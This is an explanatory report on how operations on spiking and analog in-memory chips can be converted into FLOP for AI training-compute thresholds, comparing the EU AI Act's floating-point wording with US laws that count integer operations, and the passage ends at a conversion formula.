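# Converting Spiking and Analog Chip Operations into FLOP for AI Compute Thresholds

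## Spiking chips, synaptic operations and compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which its developer has extra legal duties. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication on numbers in the format that graphics processors (GPUs) use to train nearly all large models. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

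Experimental spiking chips pass all-or-nothing signals, called spikes, between artificial neurons. Engineers measure their work in synaptic operations, the small additions that each spike triggers. Analog in-memory chips, also experimental, multiply and add by passing electric currents through the array that stores the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training). Neither kind of chip produces a FLOP count directly, so a developer who trains a model on one has to convert the chip's operations to FLOP to tell whether the model is above or below a compute threshold. No regulator appears to have published a conversion rule.

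### What the thresholds are for

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations used to train a model. This is an amount, but writers often confuse it with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, a GPU rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format. One A100 running at that speed for a week executes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study also named *Training Compute Thresholds*, written by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that language-model training achieves only 20 to 60% of the rated speed, which raises the number to between about 90,000 and 265,000 chips.

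Regulators want a training compute figure because it costs little to calculate and is available early. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Cloud providers and other outsiders can check the figure without seeing how the developer built the model. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They would generally use later evaluations to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

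Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties still apply. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, but they neither suspend nor defer the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's legal-news article *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that set the American threshold in January 2025, although *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) still lists it among binding laws.

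The case for using compute as a proxy for capability rests on scaling laws, the measured tendency of a model's prediction errors to shrink as training compute grows. Erben and colleagues reproduce the pattern for 231 language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, counters that better data, fine-tuning and new architectures also affect capability, and that small models such as Llama-3 8B outperform the far larger Falcon 180B. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, warns that compute thresholds risk locking in specific technologies. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is imperfect but argue that this is acceptable in a first filter. Their argument is reasonable for conventional frontier models but weaker for spiking networks, because the scaling evidence comes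 from conventional models. Converting a spiking network's operations into FLOP expresses its compute in the unit the scaling laws use, but does not show that those laws hold for spiking networks.

### Multiply-accumulates in an ordinary layer

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. In a conventional network, each neuron takes the numbers that come out of the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant called the bias. Bouvier, Valentian and colleagues (2019), in *Spiking Neural Networks Hardware Implementations and Challenges*, write the calculation as

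y_j = Σ_i (w_ij · x_i) + b_j

where x_i is the output of neuron i in the earlier layer, w_ij is the weight on the connection from neuron i to neuron j, and b_j is the bias. Every connection needs one multiplication, and one addition to a running total. Engineers call the pair a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. If every one of n₁ neurons connects to every one of n₂ neurons, the layer has n₁ × n₂ connections and takes n₁ × n₂ MACs.

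One MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A neuron with n inputs performs n multiplications, n − 1 additions to sum the products and one more addition for the bias, for a total of 2n operations. The convention still applies when a processor executes the pair as a single instruction, as many do. A chip's specification may therefore list either MACs or operations, and the two figures differ by a factor of two.

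Bouvier and colleagues give the example of a small network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has 100,000 connections in its first layer and 10,000 in its second. One pass through the network therefore takes 110,000 MACs, or 220,000 FLOP. The final non-linear step at each neuron adds a little more, but most counts ignore it. The total is the same for every input, even a blank image.

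The factor of two carries through to the largest models. Erben and colleagues put the cost of a forward pass, in which the model processes its input, at about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, a token being a short piece of text. The backward pass, in which the training algorithm works out how to adjust each weight, costs about twice as much again. Training compute is therefore roughly

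C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Either figure is about four times the EU threshold. If the convention were one operation per MAC, the formula would shrink to 3 × N × D and the model would still be over the line at 1.9 × 10²⁵. A model that now counts as 1.5 × 10²⁵ would not be.

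### The spiking neuron

A spiking neuron also adds up weighted inputs, but it carries the sum forward in time. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons from Deep Learning*, trace the standard model to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg and timed how long the leg took to twitch. He concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a capacitor with a resistor across it: charge builds up while current flows in, and drains away when it stops. Engineers call the model the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and its stored charge the membrane potential, U. In the discrete form that simulators and clocked chips use, one time step is

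U(t) = β · U(t−1) + W · X(t) − θ · S(t−1)

S(t) = 1 if U(t) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the potential that carries over from one step to the next. X(t) is the input and W is its weight. S(t) is the neuron's output, either a spike or no spike, and θ is the firing threshold, which the potential has to cross before the neuron fires. The last term of the first equation is the reset, which subtracts θ from the potential at the step after a spike.

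Eshraghian and colleagues illustrate the equation with β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1. If an input spike arrives at every step, the potential climbs from 0.5 to 0.95 to 1.355, and the neuron fires at the third step. The reset and the next input together leave the potential at about 0.72, and the input after that raises it to about 1.15, so the neuron fires again. If the input had stopped after the first spike, the potential would have decayed from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.405 and so on, and the neuron would not have fired.

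The important term for counting is W · X(t). In a conventional layer the input can be any number, so the chip has to multiply. A spike is either 1 or 0, so the product is either W or 0, and the chip only needs to read the weight from memory and add it to the potential when there is a spike. This addition without a multiplication is called an accumulate (AC). On hardware that works only when a spike arrives, a connection that no spike reaches requires no arithmetic. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026), a paper that reconstructs images from the signals of retinal cells, defines a synaptic operation as one accumulation of a weight into the receiving neuron's potential, triggered by one incoming spike.

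The same paper estimates energy by a common convention for an older generation of chips, under which a MAC uses 4.6 picojoules and an accumulate uses 0.9. This fivefold ratio compares only the energy of the operations and leaves out the energy of moving data to and from memory. It is not a rate for converting between operation counts, because a MAC is two arithmetic operations and an accumulate is one.

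Even when no spike arrives, the chip has to apply the leak to each neuron's potential and compare the result with the limit. The operations this neuron update takes depend on how the designer writes the leak. Eshraghian and colleagues multiply the potential by β at every step. Bouvier and colleagues subtract a constant instead, which needs no multiplication, and the simplest designs omit the leak and need only an adder, a comparator and a memory. Two teams can therefore both report a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron when only one team's neuron uses multiplication. Eshraghian and colleagues also point out that some spiking networks accept ordinary continuous numbers at their input. The first layer of such a network performs real MACs, even if the later layers do not.

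### Three kinds of chip under one name

Many texts call all of this hardware "neuromorphic", or brain-like, but they disagree on what the word covers. Bouvier and colleagues apply it to circuits for conventional as well as spiking networks. *Evaluating Spiking MoveNet Deployability for Near-Future Onboard Spiking Satellite Pose Estimation* (2026) reserves it for devices that compute a neuron's output only when an input arrives. Neither usage is wrong, but the label is little help for counting operations. It is more useful to know how the hardware physically applies a weight to an input.

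On a digital spiking chip, ordinary logic circuits do the adding. The chip consists of many small cores, each with its own memory for weights, and the cores send one another spikes as short messages. *Emerging tech* (Smolaks, 2025), a briefing for data-centre operators, gives as examples the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker machine, which has a million processor cores, and Intel's Loihi 2 chip, which holds a million neurons. Each addition is a discrete event in a digital circuit, so the additions can in principle be counted, and the natural unit is the synaptic operation.

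An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny component, often a memristor, which is a resistor with an adjustable value. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes memristors as storing and applying a weight without needing a clock signal. When the chip applies an input as a voltage, the current through the component is the product of voltage and conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up. The array therefore performs a whole grid of MACs at once, without adders or multipliers, and produces no stream of events to record. Counting the MACs requires knowing the size of the grid and the number of times the chip used it. The precision of each result depends on electrical noise.

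A digital in-memory chip stores weights inside or right next to its arithmetic circuits, which reduces data movement, and it calculates exactly. IBM's NorthPole is the closest well-known example. Smolaks includes it in a list of neuromorphic projects but notes that IBM designed it for conventional deep-learning workloads. Its operations are therefore ordinary MACs, usually on small integers, and differ from a GPU's only in number format. Each MAC counts as two operations.

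These types can overlap. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 spiking neurons built partly as analog circuits, so its computation is both analog and event-driven.

Mixing up the types leads to mistakes. Kashif and colleagues argue that spiking hardware escapes FLOP-based rules. Their main evidence is a test in which NorthPole ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, using about one seventy-third as much energy per token as Nvidia's H100 GPU. They add that operation density, estimated "from synaptic events", was about a hundred times lower on NorthPole than on the H100. But the model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 4-bit weights and activations, and the GPUs ran the same model at higher precision. By the usual rule, it needs about 6 billion operations per token on either machine. At the 28,356 tokens per second that the NorthPole system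 achieved, that is roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The large energy saving is not evidence against counting operations, which is easy in this case.

### Why a spiking chip needs a conversion

Conversion is harder for spiking networks because the two methods Erben and colleagues recommend for measuring training compute both assume conventional hardware. The first multiplies the number of chips by their peak FLOP/s, the hours of training and the share of peak speed achieved. A chip that performs only integer accumulates has no peak FLOP/s to put into the formula. The second method, the 6 × N × D formula, assumes that every active parameter takes part in one MAC per token on the forward pass. In a spiking network, a weight may be used many times for the same input, since the network usually runs for several time steps, or not at all.

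The number of operations in a spiking network depends heavily on its input. Suppose the small network with 100 inputs is a spiking network, and an image makes 20 of the inputs and 50 of the middle neurons fire at each time step. Each input spike reaches 1,000 neurons and each middle-layer spike reaches 10, so one step takes 20,500 synaptic operations and ten steps take 205,000. A duller image with a tenth of the spikes takes 20,500 over the same ten steps. The conventional version of the network takes 220,000 FLOP for either image. Counting every connection at every step, whether or not there is a spike, gives 1.1 million accumulates for either image. The largest of these three totals for the duller image is more than fifty times the smallest, even before deciding how many FLOP a synaptic operation is worth.

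Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such systems. They propose that regulators instead ask for the energy a chip uses to produce one output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 on a test of recognising handwritten digits, against 10 to 30 millijoules for GPUs at similar accuracy. This is a sensible measure of efficiency, but it cannot replace the threshold because it describes a finished model in use, and a regulator wants a figure for training before the model is released. Low energy use also does not show that a model is weak. Meanwhile, the threshold remains in force, and a provider with unusual hardware still needs a number to compare with it.

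No existing spiking machine is likely to reach 10²⁵ on its own. The largest Loihi 2 system that Smolaks lists, built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 128 billion synapses. Even if every synapse passed a spike a thousand times a second, far more often than is normal in spiking networks, the machine would perform 1.3 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second and need about 2,500 years to reach 10²⁵. Smolaks does not expect wide deployment of the technology before 2030 to 2040. Many spiking networks are also trained on conventional digital hardware and only then moved to a spiking chip, as Patel and colleagues explain, so an ordinary FLOP count covers most or all of their training. For now, the conversion mostly concerns training split between the two kinds of hardware, and machines much larger than today's.

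Whether a synaptic operation counts toward a threshold also depends on which number formats the law covers. The weights on a spiking chip are often low-precision integers, so a synaptic operation may involve no floating-point arithmetic. Heim and Koessler count operations of any type because they expect that training may one day move away from floating-point formats. Erben and colleagues would count all precisions equally, but they name only floating-point formats. The AI Act refers to computation "measured in floating point operations", while the American order, according to Cohere, covered both integer and floating-point operations.

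## Which operations the law counts

A spiking chip with integer weights adds integers, and an analog array adds currents. Neither looks like a floating-point operation, so whether the chip's work counts toward a threshold depends on each law's wording. The EU AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, while the main American laws and proposals also mention integer operations.

### The EU definition

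Point 67 of the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these numbers as real numbers that computers typically represent as an integer of fixed precision, scaled by an exponent of a fixed base. For example, a computer can store 6.5 as the integer 13 with exponent −1 and base 2, or 13 × 2⁻¹. Because the exponent can change, the same number of bits can cover both very small and very large values. An integer format has no exponent, so 8 bits can hold only 256 evenly spaced values.

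Suppose a digital neuron has a potential of 200 and receives a spike through a connection with a weight of 13, both stored as integers. The chip calculates 200 + 13 = 213. This is a mathematical operation, but it uses no floating-point numbers, so it falls outside the plain words of point 67. An analog MAC also falls outside them, because the array multiplies a voltage by a conductance, and neither is stored as a floating-point number.

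Whether an operation counts can depend on the format of the neuron's potential. Point 67 requires only that an operation involve floating-point numbers, so adding an integer weight to a floating-point potential counts. Researchers who simulate spiking networks on GPUs usually store the potentials as 32-bit floating-point numbers. A network could therefore perform billions of floating-point operations in simulation and none on an integer chip, even if the spikes were identical.

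Some chips fall between integer and floating-point arithmetic. Lava, Intel's software for its Loihi chips, lets a programmer give a block of integer weights a shared power-of-two exponent. Each weight is then an integer scaled by an exponent of a fixed base, which is close to the Act's description of a floating-point number, even though the circuit that adds the weight to the neuron's potential handles only integers.

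The word "assignment" in the definition is also a problem. In programming, an assignment stores a value in a variable, so on a strict reading a processor performs a floating-point operation whenever it writes a floating-point number to memory. Engineers and the Commission's own formulas leave these writes out of FLOP counts, so the definition is not applied literally even to ordinary GPUs.

### Ways to reach the EU's systemic-risk category

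Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations" exceeds 10²⁵. This wording is from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

A model can also enter the systemic-risk category without crossing that threshold. Article 51(1)(a) covers any general-purpose model that has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in (a), either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A model trained without floating-point operations avoids the presumption, but it can still be subject to the systemic-risk duties.

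The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when deciding on a designation. These include the model's number of parameters, the size of its data set, its performance on benchmarks and its number of users. They also include training compute, which the Commission may measure in FLOP or infer from a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. A provider can supply all three for a spiking or analog chip without any conversion. Energy is the least reliable of the three, because the main attraction of these chips is that they use less of it. If a chip does the same work with a fiftieth of the energy, an estimate based on energy will make the training run look fifty times smaller.

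The Commission can also change the threshold itself. Article 51(3) requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when they need updating to reflect the state of the art. It could therefore lower the figure of 10²⁵, and probably add an indicator measured in synaptic operations. This power does not extend to the definition in Article 3(67), so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to bring integer operations within the meaning of "floating-point operation".

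### The Commission's counting instructions

The European Commission explains how to estimate training compute in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and its power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

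Providers may use any estimation method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission also expects them to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have a true total of up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the true total could be above or below the threshold.

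The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, for instance before training has finished. The margin does not define what counts as an operation. If one engineer counts a synaptic operation as one FLOP and another counts it as two, their totals differ by a factor of two, even if both count every spike correctly. A provider therefore has to record the choice as an assumption.

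The guidelines describe two ways to make the estimate. The hardware-based approach uses the formula

C = N · L · H · U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of GPUs "or other hardware units", L is the duration of use in seconds, H is the peak theoretical performance of each unit in FLOP/s, and U is the average share of that peak which the units achieve. The European Commission applies it to an image-generating model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips. That is 7.2 × 10⁸ seconds of GPU time. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, the result is about 10²³ FLOP.

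The architecture-based approach starts from the model instead of the machine. The provider multiplies the number of full passes made during training by the number of operations in a full pass, which consists of one forward and one backward pass. For some large language models with the dense transformer design, this reduces to the 6 × N × D formula, which the guidelines write as

C ≈ 6 · P · D

with P for the total number of parameters and D, as before, for the training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

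The 6 comes from three MACs for each weight and each token. The forward pass takes one. The backward pass takes a second to carry the error signal back through the weight to the previous layer. The third multiplies the error at the weight's output by the weight's original input, to find how the weight should change, and adds the result to a running total for that weight. Each MAC counts as two operations, so the three make six FLOP.

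The derivation fails for a spiking network, whose connections add without multiplying and may operate many times for one input or not at all. Some spiking networks also learn without a backward pass, using local rules that adjust each connection based on the activity at its two ends. The general form of the architecture-based approach still works, because a provider can count the operations the network performs to process and learn from one example. The provider then needs a rule for converting that count into FLOP.

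The hardware-based formula has a similar gap. Its wording lets a spiking or analog chip count as one of the N units, but H has to be in FLOP/s. Suppose a cluster contains 100 integer-only spiking chips and 900 GPUs that each peak at 300 trillion FLOP/s. For mixed hardware, the guidelines call for a weighted average of the peak speeds. If the provider enters zero for the spiking chips, the average across the 1,000 units is 270 trillion FLOP/s, which gives the same total as the 900 GPUs alone. Any positive speed would raise the total. The guidelines contain no rule for choosing between these entries.

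Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". They therefore have no basis for discounting an 8-bit floating-point multiplication relative to a 32-bit one, although it takes far less circuitry. Nvidia's H100 runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit floating-point format as in a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches to 8 bits can record about twice as many FLOP per hour on the same chip. It is less clear whether the equal-counting rule covers integer operations, since the quoted wording refers to floating-point precision.

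The guidelines also set a lower, indicative FLOP threshold. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Providers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties even if the model poses no systemic risk. At the unrealistically high spike rate assumed earlier, the large Loihi 2 machine at Sandia would need about 25 years to reach 10²³ synaptic operations, compared with 2,500 years for 10²⁵. The criterion allows exceptions, so a model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

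### Zero FLOP or a converted figure

A provider with an integer spiking chip can read Article 51(2) in two ways. On a literal reading, only operations that meet the definition in Article 3(67) count, so a training run made up entirely of integer synaptic operations counts as zero FLOP. On a purposive reading, which follows the provision's aim, the provider converts the chip's work into FLOP and compares the result with 10²⁵.

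The text of the definition supports the literal reading, since lawmakers mentioned only floating-point numbers. They had a broader example in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which counted "integer or floating-point operations", before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Legal certainty also favors the literal reading, because a provider that risks a fine should be able to work out its duties from the text, and the Act contains no conversion factor. A zero count would not leave a dangerous model unregulated, since the Commission could still designate it.

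The comparison with the American order is weaker than it looks. EU negotiators reached their political agreement in December 2023, only weeks after the order, and may simply have adopted the usual term for training compute without thinking about integers. The wording of Article 51(2) also supports counting operations other than floating-point ones. The provider has to add up an "amount of computation", which the Act measures in FLOP. Units often measure things of another kind. Engineers, for example, use a conversion factor to state the energy of other explosives in tonnes of TNT.

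The aim of the threshold also favours conversion. The recital that explains the threshold, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A trained network's capabilities depend on its weights and design, so it would be odd for the presumption to depend on whether integer or floating-point circuits produced those weights. The literal reading would also treat nearly identical formats very differently. Nvidia rates the H100 at the same speed for 8-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer arithmetic. Yet a developer who found a way to train a large model entirely in 8-bit integers would report zero FLOP, while a competitor doing as many operations in 8-bit floating point would report all of them.

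A purposive reading has limits too. The Court of Justice considers a provision's wording, context and purpose together, but purpose cannot override clear wording. Recital 111 is not an operative provision, and it describes FLOP as an approximation according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. That state of the art was conventional training on GPUs. A converted figure for a spiking network may predict the model's abilities poorly, and counting it would then not serve the provision's purpose.

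A court could reasonably adopt either reading, and neither a court nor the Commission appears to have chosen one for integer or analog hardware. The literal reading is stronger on the text of Article 3(67) alone, and a provider that the Commission tried to fine would probably rely on it. The purposive reading is safer for planning. For example, a model that used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on GPUs and then 6 × 10²⁴ synaptic operations on integer spiking chips would have a literal total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Counting each synaptic operation as one FLOP would raise the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

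The provider could reasonably calculate both totals and tell the Commission which reading it has used. Not notifying is the riskier choice if the Commission later adopts the purposive reading. A provider that does notify can still argue, along with its notification under Article 52 of the Act, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

The same reasoning applies to analog MACs, although a spiking chip's integer additions are exact digital arithmetic, while an analog array produces a physical quantity that a converter then turns into a number. A provider could argue that the array performs only a physical process, not a "mathematical operation", but this argument would also exclude digital adders, which are physical processes too. Any digital floating-point work around the array counts on either reading.

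### The 2026 amendments

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left all of this in place. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they change only one existing definition in Article 3, on safety components, and add two for smaller companies. The amended list on the institute's *Article 3* page keeps the same wording for floating-point operations. In the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so the classification rule in Article 51 is also unchanged.

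The Omnibus restated the procedure for delegated acts and kept the Commission's power under Article 51(3). The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual act within three months of receiving it, and can extend that period by another three months. Adding an indicator for spiking hardware would therefore take the Commission at least several months.

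The European Commission has promised to review its guidelines when technology, the market or practical experience requires it, and may amend or withdraw them. It does not appear to have replaced the 2025 version.

### The American wording

American drafters have mostly avoided the EU's difficulty by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. It also set a threshold for computing clusters of 10²⁰ such operations per second. A synaptic operation on an integer chip adds two integers, so it fits this wording without any argument about the law's purpose. An analog MAC fits less easily, because a current is neither an integer nor a floating-point number. However, many analog arrays take in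 and return integers through converters at their edges, so a regulator could fairly treat the whole step as integer arithmetic.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a rule to implement the order's reporting duties. The rule's unit was "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". The "e.g." makes the two number formats examples instead of a complete list. This matters for analog hardware because a multiplication and addition that an array performs with currents is a computational operation in the ordinary sense of the words. The Bureau had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

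The Bureau also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a January 2025 export control (classification number 4E091) on the weights of advanced closed models. That control did not restrict the count to floating-point arithmetic. It was part of a wider export rule that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 it would not enforce and planned to rescind.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", the same unit as the revoked federal order. Under the law, the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department could use these reviews to address analog hardware.

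New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10²⁶ "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)". Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Both states' wording includes integer operations, so integer synaptic operations count under either law, though the text the legislature passed covers analog MACs more clearly. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and until then California's is the only one of these American thresholds in use.

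The choice of unit can matter more than the size of the threshold. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, yet a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ integer synaptic operations would exceed it but count as zero under the literal reading of the AI Act.

| Law or text | Unit named | Status in October 2026 | Integer synaptic operations | Analog MACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | Floating-point operations | In force | Literal reading: no. Purposive reading: yes, after conversion | Literal reading: no. Purposive reading: yes, after conversion |
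| Commission guidelines, 2025 | FLOP, at any floating-point precision | Current, not binding | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Executive Order 14110 | Integer or floating-point operations | Revoked January 2025 | Yes | Arguable |
| Commerce Department reporting rule, 2024 | Computational operations, with integer and floating-point as examples | Proposed only | Yes | Probably |
| Export control 4E091 | Operations | Not enforced; rescission announced May 2025 | Probably | Probably |
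| California SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes | Arguable |
| New York RAISE Act | Computational operations, with integer and floating-point as examples (text passed in June 2025) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yes | Probably, on the June 2025 wording |

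## Deciding which part of the training needs converting

The dispute over integer and analog operations matters only when a spiking or analog chip did some of the training, and most spiking models are trained entirely on other hardware. A developer therefore has to establish which machine did which work, and whether the law counts that work as training, before choosing a conversion factor.

### What the EU counts as training

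Recital 111 of the AI Act covers computation used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

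If a provider generates 100 private training samples with a model and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it builds a model from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts. The Commission excludes compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, training auxiliary models such as reward models, and recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

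These rules apply to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For the 10²³ FLOP threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a provider may need two totals for the same model.

Erben and colleagues propose a test for doubtful cases. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, so counting only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the computation.

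The same test applies to chip-in-the-loop training, in which a spiking chip runs the network forward and a GPU calculates the weight changes from the chip's output. The chip's synaptic operations belong in the total even though the chip changes no weights, because the GPU needs its spikes to calculate the changes. Running a finished network to measure its accuracy or energy use, as many published experiments on spiking chips do, does not count.

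### Spiking networks trained on GPUs

The backward pass calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, which is hard to do with spikes. A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the firing threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its slope can't be used to tell which way to move the weight. The usual solution is a surrogate gradient. The network still sends all-or-nothing spikes on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the software replaces the jump with a smooth curve that has a usable slope. Backpropagation through time then works backward through every time step as if each were another layer.

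All of this is ordinary GPU arithmetic. In the small network with 110,000 connections, a GPU that processes every connection at ten time steps performs about

110,000 × 10 × 6 = 6.6 million FLOP

for each training image. The 205,000 synaptic operations from the earlier example are only about 3% of that. Reporting them instead would be a mistake, because the GPU also multiplied the zeros and ran the backward pass.

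Time steps and recomputation can both distort the estimate. If a spiking language model takes four time steps per token, the provider has to multiply the result of the 6 × N × D formula by four. SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with up to 216 million parameters that Zhu, Zhao and colleagues described in 2023, avoids this problem by treating each token as one time step. Backpropagation through time has to keep the state of every neuron at every step, so developers often save memory by discarding states and recomputing them later. The European Commission does not require providers to count the recomputation, but a figure based on GPU hours includes it.

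The *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger example, a family that includes models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The team trained them for weeks on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, and the 7-billion model achieved 23.4% of the hardware's rated speed. At this efficiency, 1,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about that of an Nvidia H100, would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in eight weeks, roughly a ninth of the EU threshold.

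SpikingBrain does not fit neatly into the surrogate-gradient category. The team started from the weights of a conventional model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, changed the architecture and continued pre-training with about 2% of the data that training from scratch would need. The Qwen2.5 models were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. For 7.6 billion parameters, the 6 × N × D formula gives about 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the original training, and the continued pre-training adds about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Under the rule on existing weights, the cumulative total is about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, none of which needs converting. This is above 10²³ and well below 10²⁵.

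The Commission has a separate, indicative criterion for whether the SpikingBrain team would be the model's provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The team's extra 2% is far below that.

### Conventional networks turned into spiking ones

A developer can also train a conventional network on GPUs and then replace its neurons with spiking ones, which Eshraghian and colleagues call shadow training. The spiking neuron's firing rate represents the conventional neuron's output, so an output of 0.3 becomes three spikes in ten time steps. The developer runs sample inputs through the network to find the range of each neuron's output, then rescales the weights or firing thresholds so that the rates match. Almost all the training compute is used to train the conventional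 network and is already measured in FLOP. The sample runs add very little, and they are also measured in FLOP if done on a GPU.

A spiking network that copies its weights from a conventional model also takes on that model's training compute for legal purposes. If a developer instead trains a new spiking network to imitate the conventional model's answers, a technique called distillation, the European Commission does not count the conventional model's training compute. For a conventional model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the converted network's total starts at 9 × 10²⁴ and the distilled network's total starts near zero, even if the two end up equally capable. The distilled network's total still includes its own training compute and any compute used to generate private training data with the conventional model.

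Synaptic operations need converting only if the developer goes on to fine-tune the network on the spiking chip. This fine-tuning often changes only the last layer, but the forward operations in the frozen earlier layers still count, because the updates depend on them.

The developer can check whether this fine-tuning matters before choosing a conversion factor. If G is the FLOP performed on GPUs and S is the number of synaptic operations performed on the chip during training, the model reaches the EU threshold when each synaptic operation is worth

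k = (10²⁵ − G) / S

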